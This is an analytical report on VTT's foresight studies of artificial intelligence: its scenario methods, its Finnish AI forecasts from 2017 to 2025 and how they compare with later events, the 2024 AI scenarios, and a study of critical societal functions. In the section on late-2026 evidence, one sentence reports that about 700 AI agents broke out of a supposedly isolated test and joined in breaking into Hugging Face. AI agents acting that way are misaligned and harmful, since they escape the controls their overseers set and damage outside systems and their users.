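# VTT's foresight studies on artificial intelligence

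## VTT's foresight group and how it builds scenarios

VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland is the country's largest applied research organisation. The Finnish state owns all of it, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment steers it (VTT, 2026). In April 2026 it employed about 2,340 people, most of them in Espoo, next to Helsinki (VTT, 2026). In 2025 it received a government grant of €99.7 million, roughly a third of its total income. The rest was net turnover of about €198 million, from commissions and from research funding won in open competition.

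VTT has a research group that works on foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. The group serves companies, ministries and public bodies, and also publishes work on its own initiative. It studies artificial intelligence because clients want to know where the technology is heading and how it will affect Finnish industry and society, and it also uses AI as a tool. Few of its publications are about AI alone. Most are trend reports, wider studies in which AI is one of several drivers of change, or expert reviews, in which specialists use literature, data and their own judgement to summarise the state and direction of a technology.

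### The group and its people

Until the summer of 2026, the foresight researchers belonged to a research area called Foresight and Data Economy. Around a hundred people delivered VTT's foresight services in January 2024, according to a VTT press release (2024). That count includes a data team and impact assessment specialists as well as the business foresight team, so presumably considerably fewer people write scenarios.

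The press release announced Arho Suominen's appointment as Research Professor of Strategic Foresight. Suominen came from Nokia, where he had worked on analytics and trend forecasting for senior management. At VTT he sets the research agenda. He specialises in tech mining, the use of software to trace technological change through large collections of documents. Kalle Kantola was then the area's vice president. *Peter Ylén*, an undated profile on the website of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, gives Ylén's title as Foresight and Data Economy Lead. Ylén is a principal scientist who builds simulation models of technical, social and business processes. It is unclear how Kantola's and Ylén's posts divided the work, because VTT's portal page *BA46 Foresight and data economy* still listed Kantola as the owner of a foresight project that began in January 2026. VTT lists both Ylén and Suominen on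 a project that used system dynamics, a way of simulating how quantities affect one another through feedback over time, to assess the effects of research and innovation policy.

VTT has since merged its three business areas into two, Digital systems and Materials and energy, and ended the employment of 175 people (VTT 2026). The new model took effect on 1 August 2026. VTT also set up a Digital transformation unit under Tua Huomo, to speed up the use of AI and data in research, and an Incubation and strategy unit under Laura Juvonen. It did not say in either announcement where foresight would go, and nobody listed in VTT's *Executive leadership team* has "foresight" in their job title. The name Foresight and Data Economy and the figure of a hundred staff are best read as describing the group before August 2026.

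### Forecasts, scenarios, visions and roadmaps

Forecasts, scenarios, visions and roadmaps are easy to confuse. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, ideally with a number and a date so that it can be proved wrong. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. Scenarios therefore come in sets, to help people prepare for several outcomes at once. A vision describes a future that somebody wants, and a vision paper adds the steps that would lead there. A roadmap puts such steps in order, with times and preferably names attached.

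VTT does not always make this distinction when it addresses clients. Its *Why Chief Sustainability Officers need to understand strategic foresight* presents alternative futures as a way to prepare for the best case, the worst case and the most likely case. But a set of futures that includes a "most likely" case is a forecast with a margin on either side, and managers who receive one will tend to plan for that case.

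A common technique for avoiding this is the scenario matrix, which makes four scenarios by crossing two uncertain factors, each with two outcomes. The researchers first list everything that could change the client's world. They set aside whatever looks predictable, such as an ageing population, because it will be the same in every scenario. From the rest they pick two factors that matter a great deal and whose outcomes nobody can predict. Suppose a Finnish machine builder cannot tell whether its export markets will stay open, or whether its customers will let software run their plants. The firm might sell software worldwide if both happen, or repair conventional machines for customers close to home if neither does. The group writes a story for each of the four scenarios and asks how the firm's present strategy would fare in it. This shows the firm whether its strategy is robust enough to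 work in all four or is a bet on one of them.

The scenarios depend mostly on the choice of factors. The factors have to be roughly independent. If closed markets always slowed automation, for example, one of the four worlds could not occur. Two factors is a practical limit, because each extra factor doubles the number of worlds. Three would give eight, more than most workshop participants can keep distinct.

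### The five parts of the process

*Strategic foresight*, the web page on which VTT offers the service to companies, divides the work into five parts: framing the starting point, examining the operating environment, identifying alternative futures, identifying strategic targets and creating solutions. The page gives little detail on what each part involves and produces, but VTT's accounts of client projects provide much of it.

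In the framing stage, VTT considers the client's question and business. For Hartwall, a Finnish drinks company that commissioned a study of its technological future, VTT began by mapping the organisation and the business areas vulnerable to coming changes. By the end of this stage, VTT has set which activities and outside changes the study will cover, and how many years ahead.

The researchers gather most of their data when they examine the operating environment. They do horizon scanning, a systematic search of many sources for early signs of change, and they look for megatrends, the broad, slow changes that they expect to continue for a decade or more. VTT's method for this stage, Future Radar, produces a chart, laid out like a radar screen, of emerging technologies, business models and other opportunities. For Hartwall, VTT's specialists searched for candidates with data mining, machine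 learning and expert interviews, and the finished radar showed 60 technologies. VTT's *Case* on its work for the Chemical Industry Federation of Finland reports that the researchers also ranked what they found and wrote a "trend card" describing each signal in detail. A related method, Future Customer, combines research methods from several disciplines to work out how customers and consumers may behave. VTT's guidebook on corporate foresight has a chapter on the subject.

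Computer text analysis is also used mainly at this stage. VTT named large language models among its foresight methods in early 2024, and by 2026 four of its researchers had submitted a journal article on mapping innovations with language models and knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Software can get through far more documents than a project team can. But a model that summarises what many people have written will be good at finding established trends and may miss early signs of change, which few people have written about. VTT lists a contribution by Suominen and A. Wallin on AI-based scenarios and bias in foresight for a research symposium in August 2025. Earlier that year, Suominen gave the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future an expert statement on the use of AI in foresight, titled *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (Suominen, 2025).

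VTT turns to experts when documents can't answer a question about the future. One of its methods is Delphi, a survey in rounds in which each expert sees the others' anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity prevents a famous professor or senior manager from settling the matter by rank. VTT does not tie Delphi to one part of its process. It could help judge which signals matter, or identify questions that still divide experts after several rounds, which are natural candidates for the axes of a scenario matrix. Suominen and two colleagues published a Delphi study in 2026 on what they call the transition to strategic capitalism.

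VTT identifies alternative futures by turning the sorted signals into scenarios. It did this with the lift and escalator maker KONE, for scenarios about sustainable and resilient city life. The scenarios and the client's own ambitions then guide the choice of strategic targets, which should lead to a vision, a list of research priorities and a roadmap. For Hartwall, VTT and company staff judged the business impact of each technology in workshops and used the results to draw up a development roadmap.

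VTT creates solutions with a method called Futures Design, which applies business and service design techniques to the opportunities found earlier. The output is a new product, service or business model. At this stage the work is ordinary product development rather than foresight, though with an unusually long time horizon.

### A project from start to finish

Clients do not have to buy all five parts, and VTT's work for Metsä Group, a forest industry company, left one out. Metsä Group commissioned two parallel projects, one on digital technologies and one on the process technologies used in its mills. According to VTT's *Case* on the company, the aim was to anticipate technological disruption 5 to 15 years ahead and to find new business in it.

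VTT's researchers built a radar for each field from their own knowledge base and from conversations with VTT's technology specialists. Five workshops followed across the two projects. Participants from Metsä Group's different business areas prepared by considering how a given technology might affect their own part of the company. In the workshops they interpreted, grouped and ranked the signals. The two projects ran separately until a joint day at the end, when the participants pooled their findings and used them to invent businesses the company might one day run. They produced 14 "radical new business visions", and VTT linked these to the capabilities and technologies they would require. VTT's account does not list the visions, presumably because they are commercially sensitive.

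In the same account, Antti-Jussi Tahvanainen, a research team leader at VTT, explains that the radar supplies building blocks that can be combined into alternative scenarios and a desired vision, and that a roadmap then makes the necessary actions concrete. Yet the project as VTT describes it went straight from radar to visions without alternative scenarios, and the four phases of the Hartwall project don't include them either. This may be sensible for a company looking for ideas, but VTT does not report testing the 14 visions against a world in which, say, wood became scarce or export markets closed. On this evidence, much of what VTT sells as strategic foresight is a structured search for opportunities in which scenarios are optional.

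### Starting from the future: Finland in 2102

In the vision paper *The tipping point*, Nuutinen, Apilo and colleagues (2022) work backwards, first describing life in Finland in 2102 and then asking what people should do today to bring it about. The four authors were all VTT foresight researchers, and the paper marked VTT's 80th anniversary. They call their picture "radically rosy" and concede that nobody can foresee so far ahead. They wanted to provoke ideas and action, and started from the premise that in 80 years everyday life would be safe and meaningful in a clean environment.

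The vision was based on interviews. Twenty experts took part in the interviews and an accompanying podcast, and two of them, Mikko Dufva of Sitra and Markku Wilenius of the University of Turku, also commented on the vision and helped shape it in a workshop. It has five themes: environment, everyday life, health, food, and safety and security. Each theme ends with a list of "keys to the solution". These include starting to replace Finland's oil- and petrochemical-based infrastructure, settling who owns health data and who may use them, and developing quantum cryptography alongside quantum computers. The keys are directions more than steps, and they have no dates, costs or responsible bodies, so a ministry would have to do most of the planning itself to use them as a roadmap.

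AI appears throughout, always as a helper. In the Finland of 2102, AI and robots take over hazardous and burdensome tasks. AI also helps decide which treatment a patient needs and fends off cyberattacks much as an immune system fends off disease, while AI assistants make decisions at work easier. The 2102 date for these assistants soon looked too late, since VTT's own foresight staff were working with large language models about fifteen months after the paper came out.

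The difference from a scenario study matters most in the passage on data. Nuutinen and colleagues imagine a society in which people share data openly, everyday systems have automatic access to it, and digital monitoring enforces the rules. They argue that totalitarian rule could hardly arise there because everyone would have the same information. That may be true, but the same sensors and monitoring could serve a government that keeps the access to itself. In a scenario matrix, control over data would be an obvious axis, and the researchers would have had to describe the bad world as carefully as the good one. A vision lets them assume the problem has been solved, here by regulation that has "reached an ideal level over time". They do add safeguards, including personal "digital shields" with which people limit what others see, but they do not explore how the good outcome might fail to come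 about, which a government planning for it would need to know.

Neither method produces probabilities. A matrix doesn't show how likely each of its four scenarios is, and a vision describes what its writers hope for, however unlikely. A company deciding how much to spend on protection against one of the four scenarios needs at least rough odds, which it must get from forecasters or its own judgement. The lack of odds also makes the work hard to evaluate afterwards. One can score a forecast once its date has passed, but a set of scenarios is clearly wrong only if the actual outcome falls outside all of them.

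Both methods also depend on whom the researchers ask. Ten of the 20 experts behind the 2102 vision worked for VTT, including its chief executive at the time, Antti Vasara, and one came from a ministry. Since half the group were technologists at a research centre, it is not very surprising that the group saw research and new technology as a large part of the answer on nearly every theme. Scenario workshops have a similar weakness, since a factor that no participant thinks of cannot become an axis. Delphi limits the influence of a panel's most senior members, but it does not correct for bias in how the panel was chosen.

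One current VTT project, *FORECO* (Foresight in Ecosystems), would involve more companies in shared foresight. It starts from the observation that firms in the same supply chain increasingly practise foresight, but each on its own. Three large manufacturers, ABB, Kempower and Meyer Turku, are bringing their business networks into the project, and VTT is working on it with LUT University and the University of Turku until June 2028.

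## Expert reviews and trend reports on where AI is heading

VTT's views on where AI is heading appear in expert reviews, a trend report, a talk and a press release. None of them gives its own probabilities for its predictions, and few give dates, but they contain enough definite claims to compare with what has happened since 2017.

### The 2017 policy brief and the farming comparison

*Tuottoa ja tehokkuutta Suomeen tekoälyllä* (2017), roughly "Returns and efficiency for Finland through AI", is a VTT policy brief by research professor Heikki Ailisto and his colleagues Heli Helaakoski, Mikko Dufva and Tuomo Tuikka. It names no outside client, and VTT wanted it to bring its own view into the public debate. More than 70 VTT experts contributed through interviews and workshops, and some company representatives also gave their views.

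The four expected the automation of routine information processing to have the biggest effect in the next few years, rather than the game-playing programs and self-driving cars then in the news. They thought services such as customer advice, loan decisions, benefit claims and investment advice would change more than industry, where machines had already taken over the easy tasks. This automation is software, so a supplier can serve one more customer at almost no extra cost, and they warned that one or a few suppliers might come to dominate each field.

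The best-known number in the brief is that AI could do 25–40% of work, depending on the sector. The brief attributes this to "comprehensive studies" and says AI could do this much "already now", in 2017. Ailisto's companion article for VTT, *Finland will be a winner in the Artificial Intelligence disruption*, gives the same range as a forecast of actual use, with "many renowned researchers" predicting that AI will have automated this share of tasks in around ten years, so by about 2027. Both claims could be true only if the technology did not improve for a decade while employers adopted all of it. Neither text names the studies.

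Ailisto answered fears of mass unemployment by drawing a comparison with the mechanisation of farming. After the Second World War, about half of Finns worked in farming and forestry. Over five decades that share fell to 2.5% while production rose, and most of those who left found better-paid work. He concludes that output per working hour grew by a factor of 20. That figure appears to be 50 divided by 2.5, which measures the fall in the sector's share of workers rather than the growth in output per hour, though output per hour undoubtedly rose a great deal.

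The comparison is reassuring mainly because the earlier change was slow, and I think it is weakest on that point. Farms had to buy tractors one at a time, whereas VTT stresses in the brief that automating office work needs no investment in physical machines and can spread without limit. This is a reason to expect a faster change and less time to retrain. The earlier adjustment was also rougher than the article's conclusion suggests. VTT concedes in the brief that unemployment was at times extensive, and Ailisto mentions that some of the new jobs were in Sweden.

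Ailisto gave four reasons for expecting Finland to win: an educated population that readily adopts useful technology, close cooperation between companies, universities and VTT, regulators who allow and even encourage trials, and a research tradition going back to the neural network pioneers Teuvo Kohonen and Erkki Oja. He also cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that widespread use of AI could add 2 percentage points to Finland's annual growth in the long run.

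### Measuring Finnish AI skills, 2018–2019

The Prime Minister's Office commissioned the next review, which VTT led. An interim report mapped the field in June 2018, and *Tekoälyn kokonaiskuva ja kansallinen osaamiskartoitus* (Ailisto, Neuvonen and colleagues, 2019), the final report, followed in January 2019. Ailisto managed the project and edited the report. His co-authors were Anssi Neuvonen of VTT, Henrik Nyman of the AI company Silo AI, Marco Halén of Aalto University, and Timo Seppälä of Aalto and the economic research institute ETLA. Ministry officials formed the steering group.

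This study is mostly a survey of existing skills. The team divided AI into ten competence areas and scored Finnish research in each. They took the share of Finnish articles that appeared in the top 10% of journals and divided it by the average for the 50 countries that publish most. They repeated this with three journal rankings and averaged the results. A score of 1.32 means that Finnish articles reached top journals 32% more often than average in 2013–2017.

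| Competence area | Finland | Leading country | Use by Finnish companies or public bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 1.32 | 1.75 | Wide |
| Perception and situational awareness | 1.24 | 2.57 | Some, with a few technology firms |
| Natural language and cognition | 1.36 | 2.23 | Slight |
| Interaction with people | 1.20 | 1.64 | Few firms, some of them significant |
| Digital skills at work, problem-solving, computational creativity | 1.34 | 1.51 | Very few firms |
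| Machine learning | 1.29 | 1.57 | Growing |
| System level and systemic effects | 1.20 | 1.80 | Public bodies take it into account |
| Computing environments, platforms, ecosystems | 1.18 | 2.21 | Fairly wide |
| Robotics and machine automation | 1.19 | 1.82 | Wide |
| Ethics, regulation and law | 1.87 | 2.19 | Public bodies aware of the challenges |

For AI research as a whole, Finland scored 1.10 and came 17th, between South Korea and Austria, with about 0.5% of the world's publications. The team advised caution about the high score for ethics, which rests on few articles. The method is fast because it doesn't require waiting for other researchers to cite the work. But the team rated each article by its journal and, for machine learning, counted only journal articles. Much of the best work in that field appears at conferences, so the score may be a poor measure of how Finland compares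 with the leaders.

The team counted LinkedIn profiles with job titles in data analysis or AI at large firms in five industries. These profiles made up 0.54% of Finnair's employees on LinkedIn, compared with 0.26% at Lufthansa and 0.31% at American Airlines. The share was 0.26% at KONE and 0.04% at its competitor Schindler. Ailisto and colleagues warned that the sample was small and that companies use LinkedIn differently. They supplemented the counts with company interviews and, for education, surveyed universities about their courses. Their English summary, *Finnish AI Competences and How to Make Them Stronger* (2019), puts Finnish skills "on par with those of similar countries".

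The 2019 report makes few predictions. One is that deep neural networks, the method behind most recent advances, might soon enter the "downhill" part of the hype curve, when disappointment follows inflated expectations. The team saw promise in transfer learning, in which a system reuses what it learned on one task for another, and in learning from live data streams, and thought both would avoid the need for enormous amounts of training data. They also thought older methods based on explicit knowledge might return to the mainstream. Slides by VTT (2020) reuse the ten areas and add a scheme from the American defence research agency DARPA, in which a third wave of AI adapts to its situation and explains itself. The slides give no date for this wave beyond "the future".

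### A brick wall and an intelligence era, 2022–2024

VTT's 2022 vision paper, *Most promising technologies*, repeats more strongly the idea that AI needs too much data. The paper discusses where Finland should spend public research money, drawing on leading Finnish technology researchers and several recent policy reports. It proposes 11 fields, including AI, chosen for their potential impact and for existing Finnish expertise.

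According to its AI chapter, the applications then reaching the market were based on basic research from 30 years earlier, which had broken through because enough data had become available. Large technology companies had profited quickly, but the chapter predicts that scaling up the current form of AI would run into "a brick wall", without saying when this would happen or what it would look like. It criticises deep neural networks for image recognition as sometimes unreliable and hard to explain, and says that Finland, by contrast, had long developed methods that need little data. The chapter also rejects the common view that a small country should leave AI development to others and concentrate on applications, arguing that everyone else will do whatever is easy.

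VTT's business intelligence staff wrote its 2024 trend report, *Reimagining resilience*. The corresponding authors were Tanja Honkala, Krista Kovanen and Linnea Sinkkilä, and Neuvonen was a co-author. In the autumn of 2023, they searched hundreds of market reports, patent records, journal articles and news stories for recurring themes. They then refined the themes in discussions with the data company GlobalData, Catapult International and Sitra.

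One trend report places AI in a megatrend called "the new intelligence era". It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI and other technologies could automate activities that take up 60–70% of employees' time. The 2017 figure of 25–40% measures something different, so the two figures do not show a rise. The report's other main claim is that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity are entering an AI arms race, in which criminals use AI to write malware and automate phishing while defenders use it to spot anomalies sooner. The report also describes growing demand for openness about how companies use AI.

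These claims have no dates, and much of the AI material comes from consultancies and the World Economic Forum. The team gave the metaverse, a shared virtual space, a topic of its own, but mentioned generative AI only in a list of key technologies and in the McKinsey estimate, a year after ChatGPT came out. The metaverse topic deals mainly with industrial uses, though it includes a McKinsey forecast that the whole metaverse, including consumer uses, could generate $4–5 trillion in value by 2030. A team that looks for recurring themes in hundreds of recent sources will tend to pick up whatever the business press was excited about in the previous year or two.

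### The talk and the press release of 2025

Peter Ylén, VTT's simulation modeller, gave a talk on 21 May 2025. His slides, *Tekoälyn tilanne ja tulevaisuus* (2025) ("The state and future of AI"), are mostly about the present and past. One long example is a self-adjusting controller that keeps the acidity of an ammonia scrubber within limits. Another is a plan to combine different authorities' registers to find out which services help immigrants in Espoo find work.

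Ylén took his forward-looking figures from other sources. He got a value of $391 billion for the global AI market, and a projected fivefold rise in five years, from the website Exploding Topics. He also quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 70% of organisations would shift their focus from big data to "small and wide" data by 2025, reducing the amount of data AI needs. The deadline had arrived by the time of the talk, but he does not say in the slides whether the prediction came true.

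Ylén, in the slides, and Ailisto, in an undated VTT article, *The only way that AI can provide a new source of wealth*, both say that Finland has what it needs for a national success story but must break with its present focus on efficiency. Ailisto's reasoning is that if a company uses AI tools to improve its processes by a couple of per cent, competitors abroad can buy the same tools and get the same result, so any lasting advantage has to come from new products and services.

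VTT's press release *3 misconceptions about artificial intelligence* (October 2025) introduced two new AI professors. Arash Hajikhani, who had led a research team in the foresight area, said that AI is good at automating straightforward tasks but fails when the data are wrong or the purpose is unclear. Samuel Marchal, a cybersecurity specialist, rejected the belief that AI will take most jobs within a few years. According to the release, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is "still a long way off". Marchal added that security researchers often get more from older machine learning methods than from large language models, which make too many errors. These claims are based on the two men's own experience.

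### How the claims look in late 2026

**Automation.** Ailisto's prediction that AI would automate 25–40% of tasks within ten years, by 2027, looks likely to fail in Finland. *Suomi uhkaa pudota tekoälykehityksen vauhdista*, an undated Suomenmaa news story, cites a strategy paper's figure that only 6% of Finns used AI daily. Computer Weekly's *Finland drives AI growth amid low take-up concerns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a survey still raised concerns about take-up. This evidence misses automation that people never see, so I consider the question open. For example, the Finnish tax authority receives thousands of tip-offs a year about possible tax evasion and uses a machine learning model to set aside the low-risk ones, according to Sitra's *Datan ja tekoälyn hyödyntämisen esimerkkejä Suomesta* (2025).

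That is the kind of routine information work the 2017 brief referred to, and its forecast that AI would spread into services and office work has proved correct so far. The brief did not predict that AI would soon do non-routine work as well. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

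**The limits of deep learning.** The slump that the 2019 team thought possible did not come, and the 2022 prediction of a brick wall has so far been wrong. The strongest systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks trained on vast amounts of data. In October 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, that disproved a long-standing assumption about how hard the problem is. One of its models had found the core of the algorithm without human input. The 2019 team was partly right about transfer learning, since today's language models first learn from general text and then apply what they learned to many tasks. But they still need huge amounts of data, now at that earlier stage.

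The 2017 brief defines "strong AI" as a machine with broad understanding and human-like consciousness, and calls it "still far away". Ylén's slides use much the same definition. No test of capability can settle whether a machine is conscious, so on this definition that claim can't be checked. The 2025 statement about AGI gives no definition or date, but a year of results like those above makes it look less safe. Marchal's view on jobs has held so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

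His doubts about language models in security have held up less well, at least for attack. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. This fits the 2024 report's expectation of more capable AI attacks, though these attackers were not criminals. The forecast of an arms race is also hard to disprove because it gives no date or measure.

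Ailisto's view of Finland as a winner in AI is hard to check, because he never defined winning and the growth estimate he cited concerns the 2030s and beyond. VTT's later work undercuts two of his reasons. The first was cooperation between researchers and companies, which VTT wrote in 2022 had weakened significantly in the 2010s. Ailisto himself, in a later article, called the gap between them the main problem. The second was permissive regulation, but the 2019 team found that the law hardly ever let an algorithm make a final decision. His point about Finland's research tradition has held up better. A survey of university research published by the Confederation of Finnish Industries, EK (2025), rates Finnish AI research as internationally high-level. Finland does less well at using AI, and according to the strategy paper in Suomenmaa, it has fallen from forerunner to 15th in an international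 comparison.

The 2017 brief also urged Finland to keep successful AI companies under Finnish ownership. According to *Tekoälyn tila Suomessa* (2025), the American chip maker AMD has since acquired Silo AI, Nyman's employer at the time of the 2019 report. The brief's call for new professorships has been more successful, partly because the foundation of Silo AI's founder, Peter Sarlin, is helping to pay for 13 of them.

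### VTT's interest in the advice

VTT gets most of its income from commissions and competitive funding, and AI is part of what it sells. In 2019 it had 130 AI specialists. The report by Ailisto's team that gives this number also recommends direct funding for applied research at universities and research institutes, which would include VTT. When it came out, Erkki Ormala was reviewing whether applied research had enough resources and what VTT's role should be, as the economic affairs minister had asked him to do in June 2018. His report, *Securing Finland's competitiveness and economic growth in the 2020s* (2019), followed two months later.

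According to the 2022 paper, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence lacks the money to run the network of companies around it. VTT is one of the center's three members, and Ailisto sits on its steering group. In his later article, he calls for more research combined with risk financing.

VTT's interest does not make the advice wrong. Funding for applied research led by universities and institutes did end in 2016, and many research groups shrank afterwards. VTT's interest has not always led it to exaggerate what AI can do, either. In the 2025 press release, its professors tried to lower expectations. The bias is more likely to show in which technology VTT expects to succeed. From 2019 to 2025 its experts repeatedly expressed the hope that AI would need less data, and in 2022 they also claimed that Finland was already good at such methods. If AI did need less data, a small country without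 giant data centres would benefit, and so would its research institutes. This hope is also the part of VTT's outlook least supported by the evidence.

The measurements deserve more trust than the recommendations. Anyone with access to the same publication databases can repeat the 2019 scores, and the publication of a 17th place suggests that the aim wasn't to flatter Finnish AI. But VTT may apply for AI research funding itself, so a ministry deciding how much to spend would benefit from a second opinion from someone who won't.

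## Scenario and system studies built with experts

VTT was one of many participants in a 2024 set of worldwide AI scenarios led by two consultancies. Each scenario includes a sentence or two on Finland. In 2026, VTT completed a study with Hanken School of Economics, a Finnish business school, on what Finnish society can't do without. The study examines AI as one of several pressures on Finland.

### Four AI scenarios to 2030

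Nordic West Office, which advises companies on geopolitical change, and Miltton, a consultancy, led the 2024 work. According to Nordic West Office's *AI Scenarios* (2024), fourteen organisations from "key critical sectors" took part, and experts from several AI-related fields contributed through workshops and exercises that spring, each on a particular theme. The participants had four questions to answer:

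- How will geopolitics influence the development and use of AI?
- What will AI do to governance, security, the economy and culture?
- How will different actors' technical abilities and ethical norms affect their use of it?
- Where might actors and regions cooperate or compete?

According to Miltton's news release *AI Scenarios* (28 May 2024), the work built on Nordic West Office's Global Scenarios, a set of scenarios about world politics and the economy.

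In the first scenario, Digital Empires, a Cold War-like rivalry between the United States and China drives AI. The two compete for chips and scarce minerals, and they agree on limits for the most dangerous uses but keep testing those limits. Authoritarian states use AI to control their citizens, who accept this because living standards rise, while Western countries regulate privacy and access democratically. Governments put national technology ahead of free markets, so the big leap in productivity has not come by 2030. The European Union struggles to keep up, and Finland suffers because the EU directs its strategic investments to larger members.

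In the AI Boom scenario, the large technology companies' money and data produce the biggest productivity leap in history. AI merges with robotics and quantum technology, and growth is so fast that states begin to cooperate again. But a few people gather most of the wealth and influence, and everyone else depends on a handful of opaque and unpredictable companies. Finnish companies excel at applying AI in new sectors but are not among the top developers.

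In the Digital Maze scenario, AI disappoints. Good data run short and existing data become polluted, so models are unreliable and even the largest companies struggle to build products that raise productivity. AI remains mostly a consumer good, comparable to social media. Personal assistants interpret events to suit each user's existing beliefs, and society becomes so fragmented that a reversal is hard to imagine. Finland has some uncertain opportunities in niches where someone can protect high-quality data.

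In the AI Doom scenario, nearly all development goes into weapons. The world is close to a third world war, and people fear a "Hiroshima moment" in which a state or some other group unleashes autonomous weapons that nobody can control. The prospect of mutual destruction, rather than treaties, restrains testing. Finland is at the mercy of larger powers, though its companies may find business in military cooperation with the United States and NATO.

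Miltton lists VTT first among the collaborators, ahead of McKinsey, Microsoft and the IT services firm Avanade. Neither consultancy describes what VTT contributed or which of its experts attended, so the scenarios are best read as the consultancies' work, with some VTT input. Their content doesn't show how much VTT shaped them either. Digital Maze resembles the brick wall that VTT predicted in 2022, and its niches of good data match VTT's hopes for Finland. But in AI Boom, Finland prospers by applying AI developed by others, the strategy that VTT's 2022 paper argued against.

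The two firms name no client who commissioned the scenarios, but both have a commercial interest. Nordic West Office offers companies workshops that use the scenarios to produce an action plan, and Miltton sells AI services. Microsoft's involvement is also a little awkward, because one scenario warns of dependence on a few technology giants.

The scenarios divide fairly neatly by who is in charge, with states in charge in Digital Empires and AI Doom, and companies in AI Boom and Digital Maze. Each pair has a better and a worse outcome. This looks like a scenario matrix, but neither firm names any axes or explains why it chose these four worlds. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, explains more of its method in *Kyberturvallisuuden skenaariot 2035* (2026), a set of four cyber security scenarios. It held four workshops and four in-depth interviews, chose the eight most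 influential drivers of change, and listed alternative developments for each in a "futures table". Each scenario combines one alternative from every row. With three alternatives per driver, such a table would allow 6,561 combinations, so readers need to know how the researchers narrowed them to four.

### What Finland cannot do without

A critical function is a service or capability without which society cannot meet its basic needs. Christian Fjäder, professor of practice at Hanken, explains in Hanken's *New research project maps the vital functions of Finnish society* (2025) that Finland's security strategies still used definitions more than 20 years old. The Prime Minister's Office commissioned VTT and Hanken to update the definitions in a project running from June 2025 to June 2026. Hanken's research database lists Hanken as the lead and VTT as its partner. Hanken's share of the funding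 was €98,085. Fjäder headed Hanken's team of four, and Peter Ylén, VTT's simulation modeller, presented the results for VTT.

Hanken's *Future of Critical Functions (FUFU)* set out a plan with three steps. The researchers would first use horizon scanning and "systemic tools" to map today's critical functions, their dependencies on one another, and the pressures building up. They would then analyse scenarios for the next 20 years and assess how each would affect those functions. Finally, they would develop and pilot a forward-looking way of managing national security. They also held expert workshops, which produced some of the findings on AI.

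Their main conclusion is that no fixed list of critical functions can be right for long. Hanken's *Study*, a summary of the results, gives four criteria instead. They are *needs*, the basic things society has to provide; *scarcity*, how limited the resources for providing them are; *urgency*, how pressing the matter is for society; and *access*, whether people can use the service. Urgency can change with the season, since a town needs district heating within hours in January but can wait weeks for it in July. Access can fail even when everything else works, as when a customer without a smartphone can't log in to their bank.

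The researchers group critical functions by the need they serve, which gives eight areas:

- water and food
- security
- health and wellbeing
- transport and infrastructure
- livelihoods and the economy
- information and people's understanding of it
- equality
- democracy

All eight areas depend on a reliable energy supply and on digital capabilities. Waterworks need electricity for their pumps, hospitals need their records, and shops need working payment systems. Energy and digital systems also depend on each other, since data centres run on electricity and grid operators use data links to balance supply and demand. A fault in either can therefore affect all eight areas. The researchers expect the main energy problem to be weather-driven swings in prices and supply, more than outright shortage.

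The criteria fit some areas better than others. It is easy to say how many hours a hospital can go without power, but democracy and equality erode over years, with no identifiable moment of failure. Fjäder describes trust, the quality of information and young people's confidence in the future as resources that a country takes decades to build but can lose quickly. Still, an official who ranks functions by urgency will tend to put these last.

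### Dependence on AI and foreign clouds

The final report found that critical systems are coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can manage the dependence, according to *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta* ("Researchers warn Finland about AI dependence") (Jarmala, 2026), which the news site Verkkouutiset published on 27 August, the day the report came out. Transport, health care, security and democratic decision-making already need digital systems to work, and private, often foreign, companies provide many of these systems. The finding compares two speeds that are both hard to measure. A count of the critical services that would stop if a given AI supplier withdrew would make the finding much easier to check in a few years.

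The second finding is that a supplier of AI services can change how it charges, which can change the cost of running a critical function at short notice. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one supplier's model can't easily refuse to pay. The researchers therefore want public buyers to assess a supplier's likely future business model and pricing as well as today's price. This is sensible but difficult, because suppliers may not know what they will charge in three years. A contract that caps price rises or makes it cheap to leave would probably protect the buyer better than a forecast.

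Experts in the workshops also saw storing critical data on foreign servers and relying on single cloud providers as a growing weakness. Jarmala gives official registers and patient data as examples. The researchers argue that geopolitical change makes it necessary to reassess who owns such data and where the servers are. Keeping all the data in Finland is also risky, because the country has a hostile neighbour and a copy of the population register abroad would survive an attack on Finnish data centres. Foreign storage is most dangerous when there is no second copy, or when a foreign company or government can block access to the only one.

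The study makes eleven recommendations. Two deal directly with AI. The government should coordinate the use of AI in critical functions and manage its risks, and public bodies should make algorithmic decision-making more transparent and accountable. Several others are indirectly relevant to AI. The researchers propose a permanent national coordination mechanism and a continuous review of which functions are critical. They would set time-based thresholds for resilience, which presumably means deciding in advance how long each function can be down before it causes serious harm. They also want the state to identify where in each system a disruption would do the most damage. In general, they favour decentralised and complementary solutions over centralised ones.

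### How one cloud failure could spread

Data centres, cloud services and major telecommunications links are such points, according to the study. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five public services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they run on separate systems, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If they all run on one cloud service with a 1% chance of failing, all five fail together about one day in a hundred.

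In a hypothetical example, a hospital region keeps its patient records with a foreign cloud provider and uses the provider's AI tool to summarise each patient's history and suggest whom to treat first. The national benefits agency rents space from the same provider. A faulty update then brings down the provider's login system.

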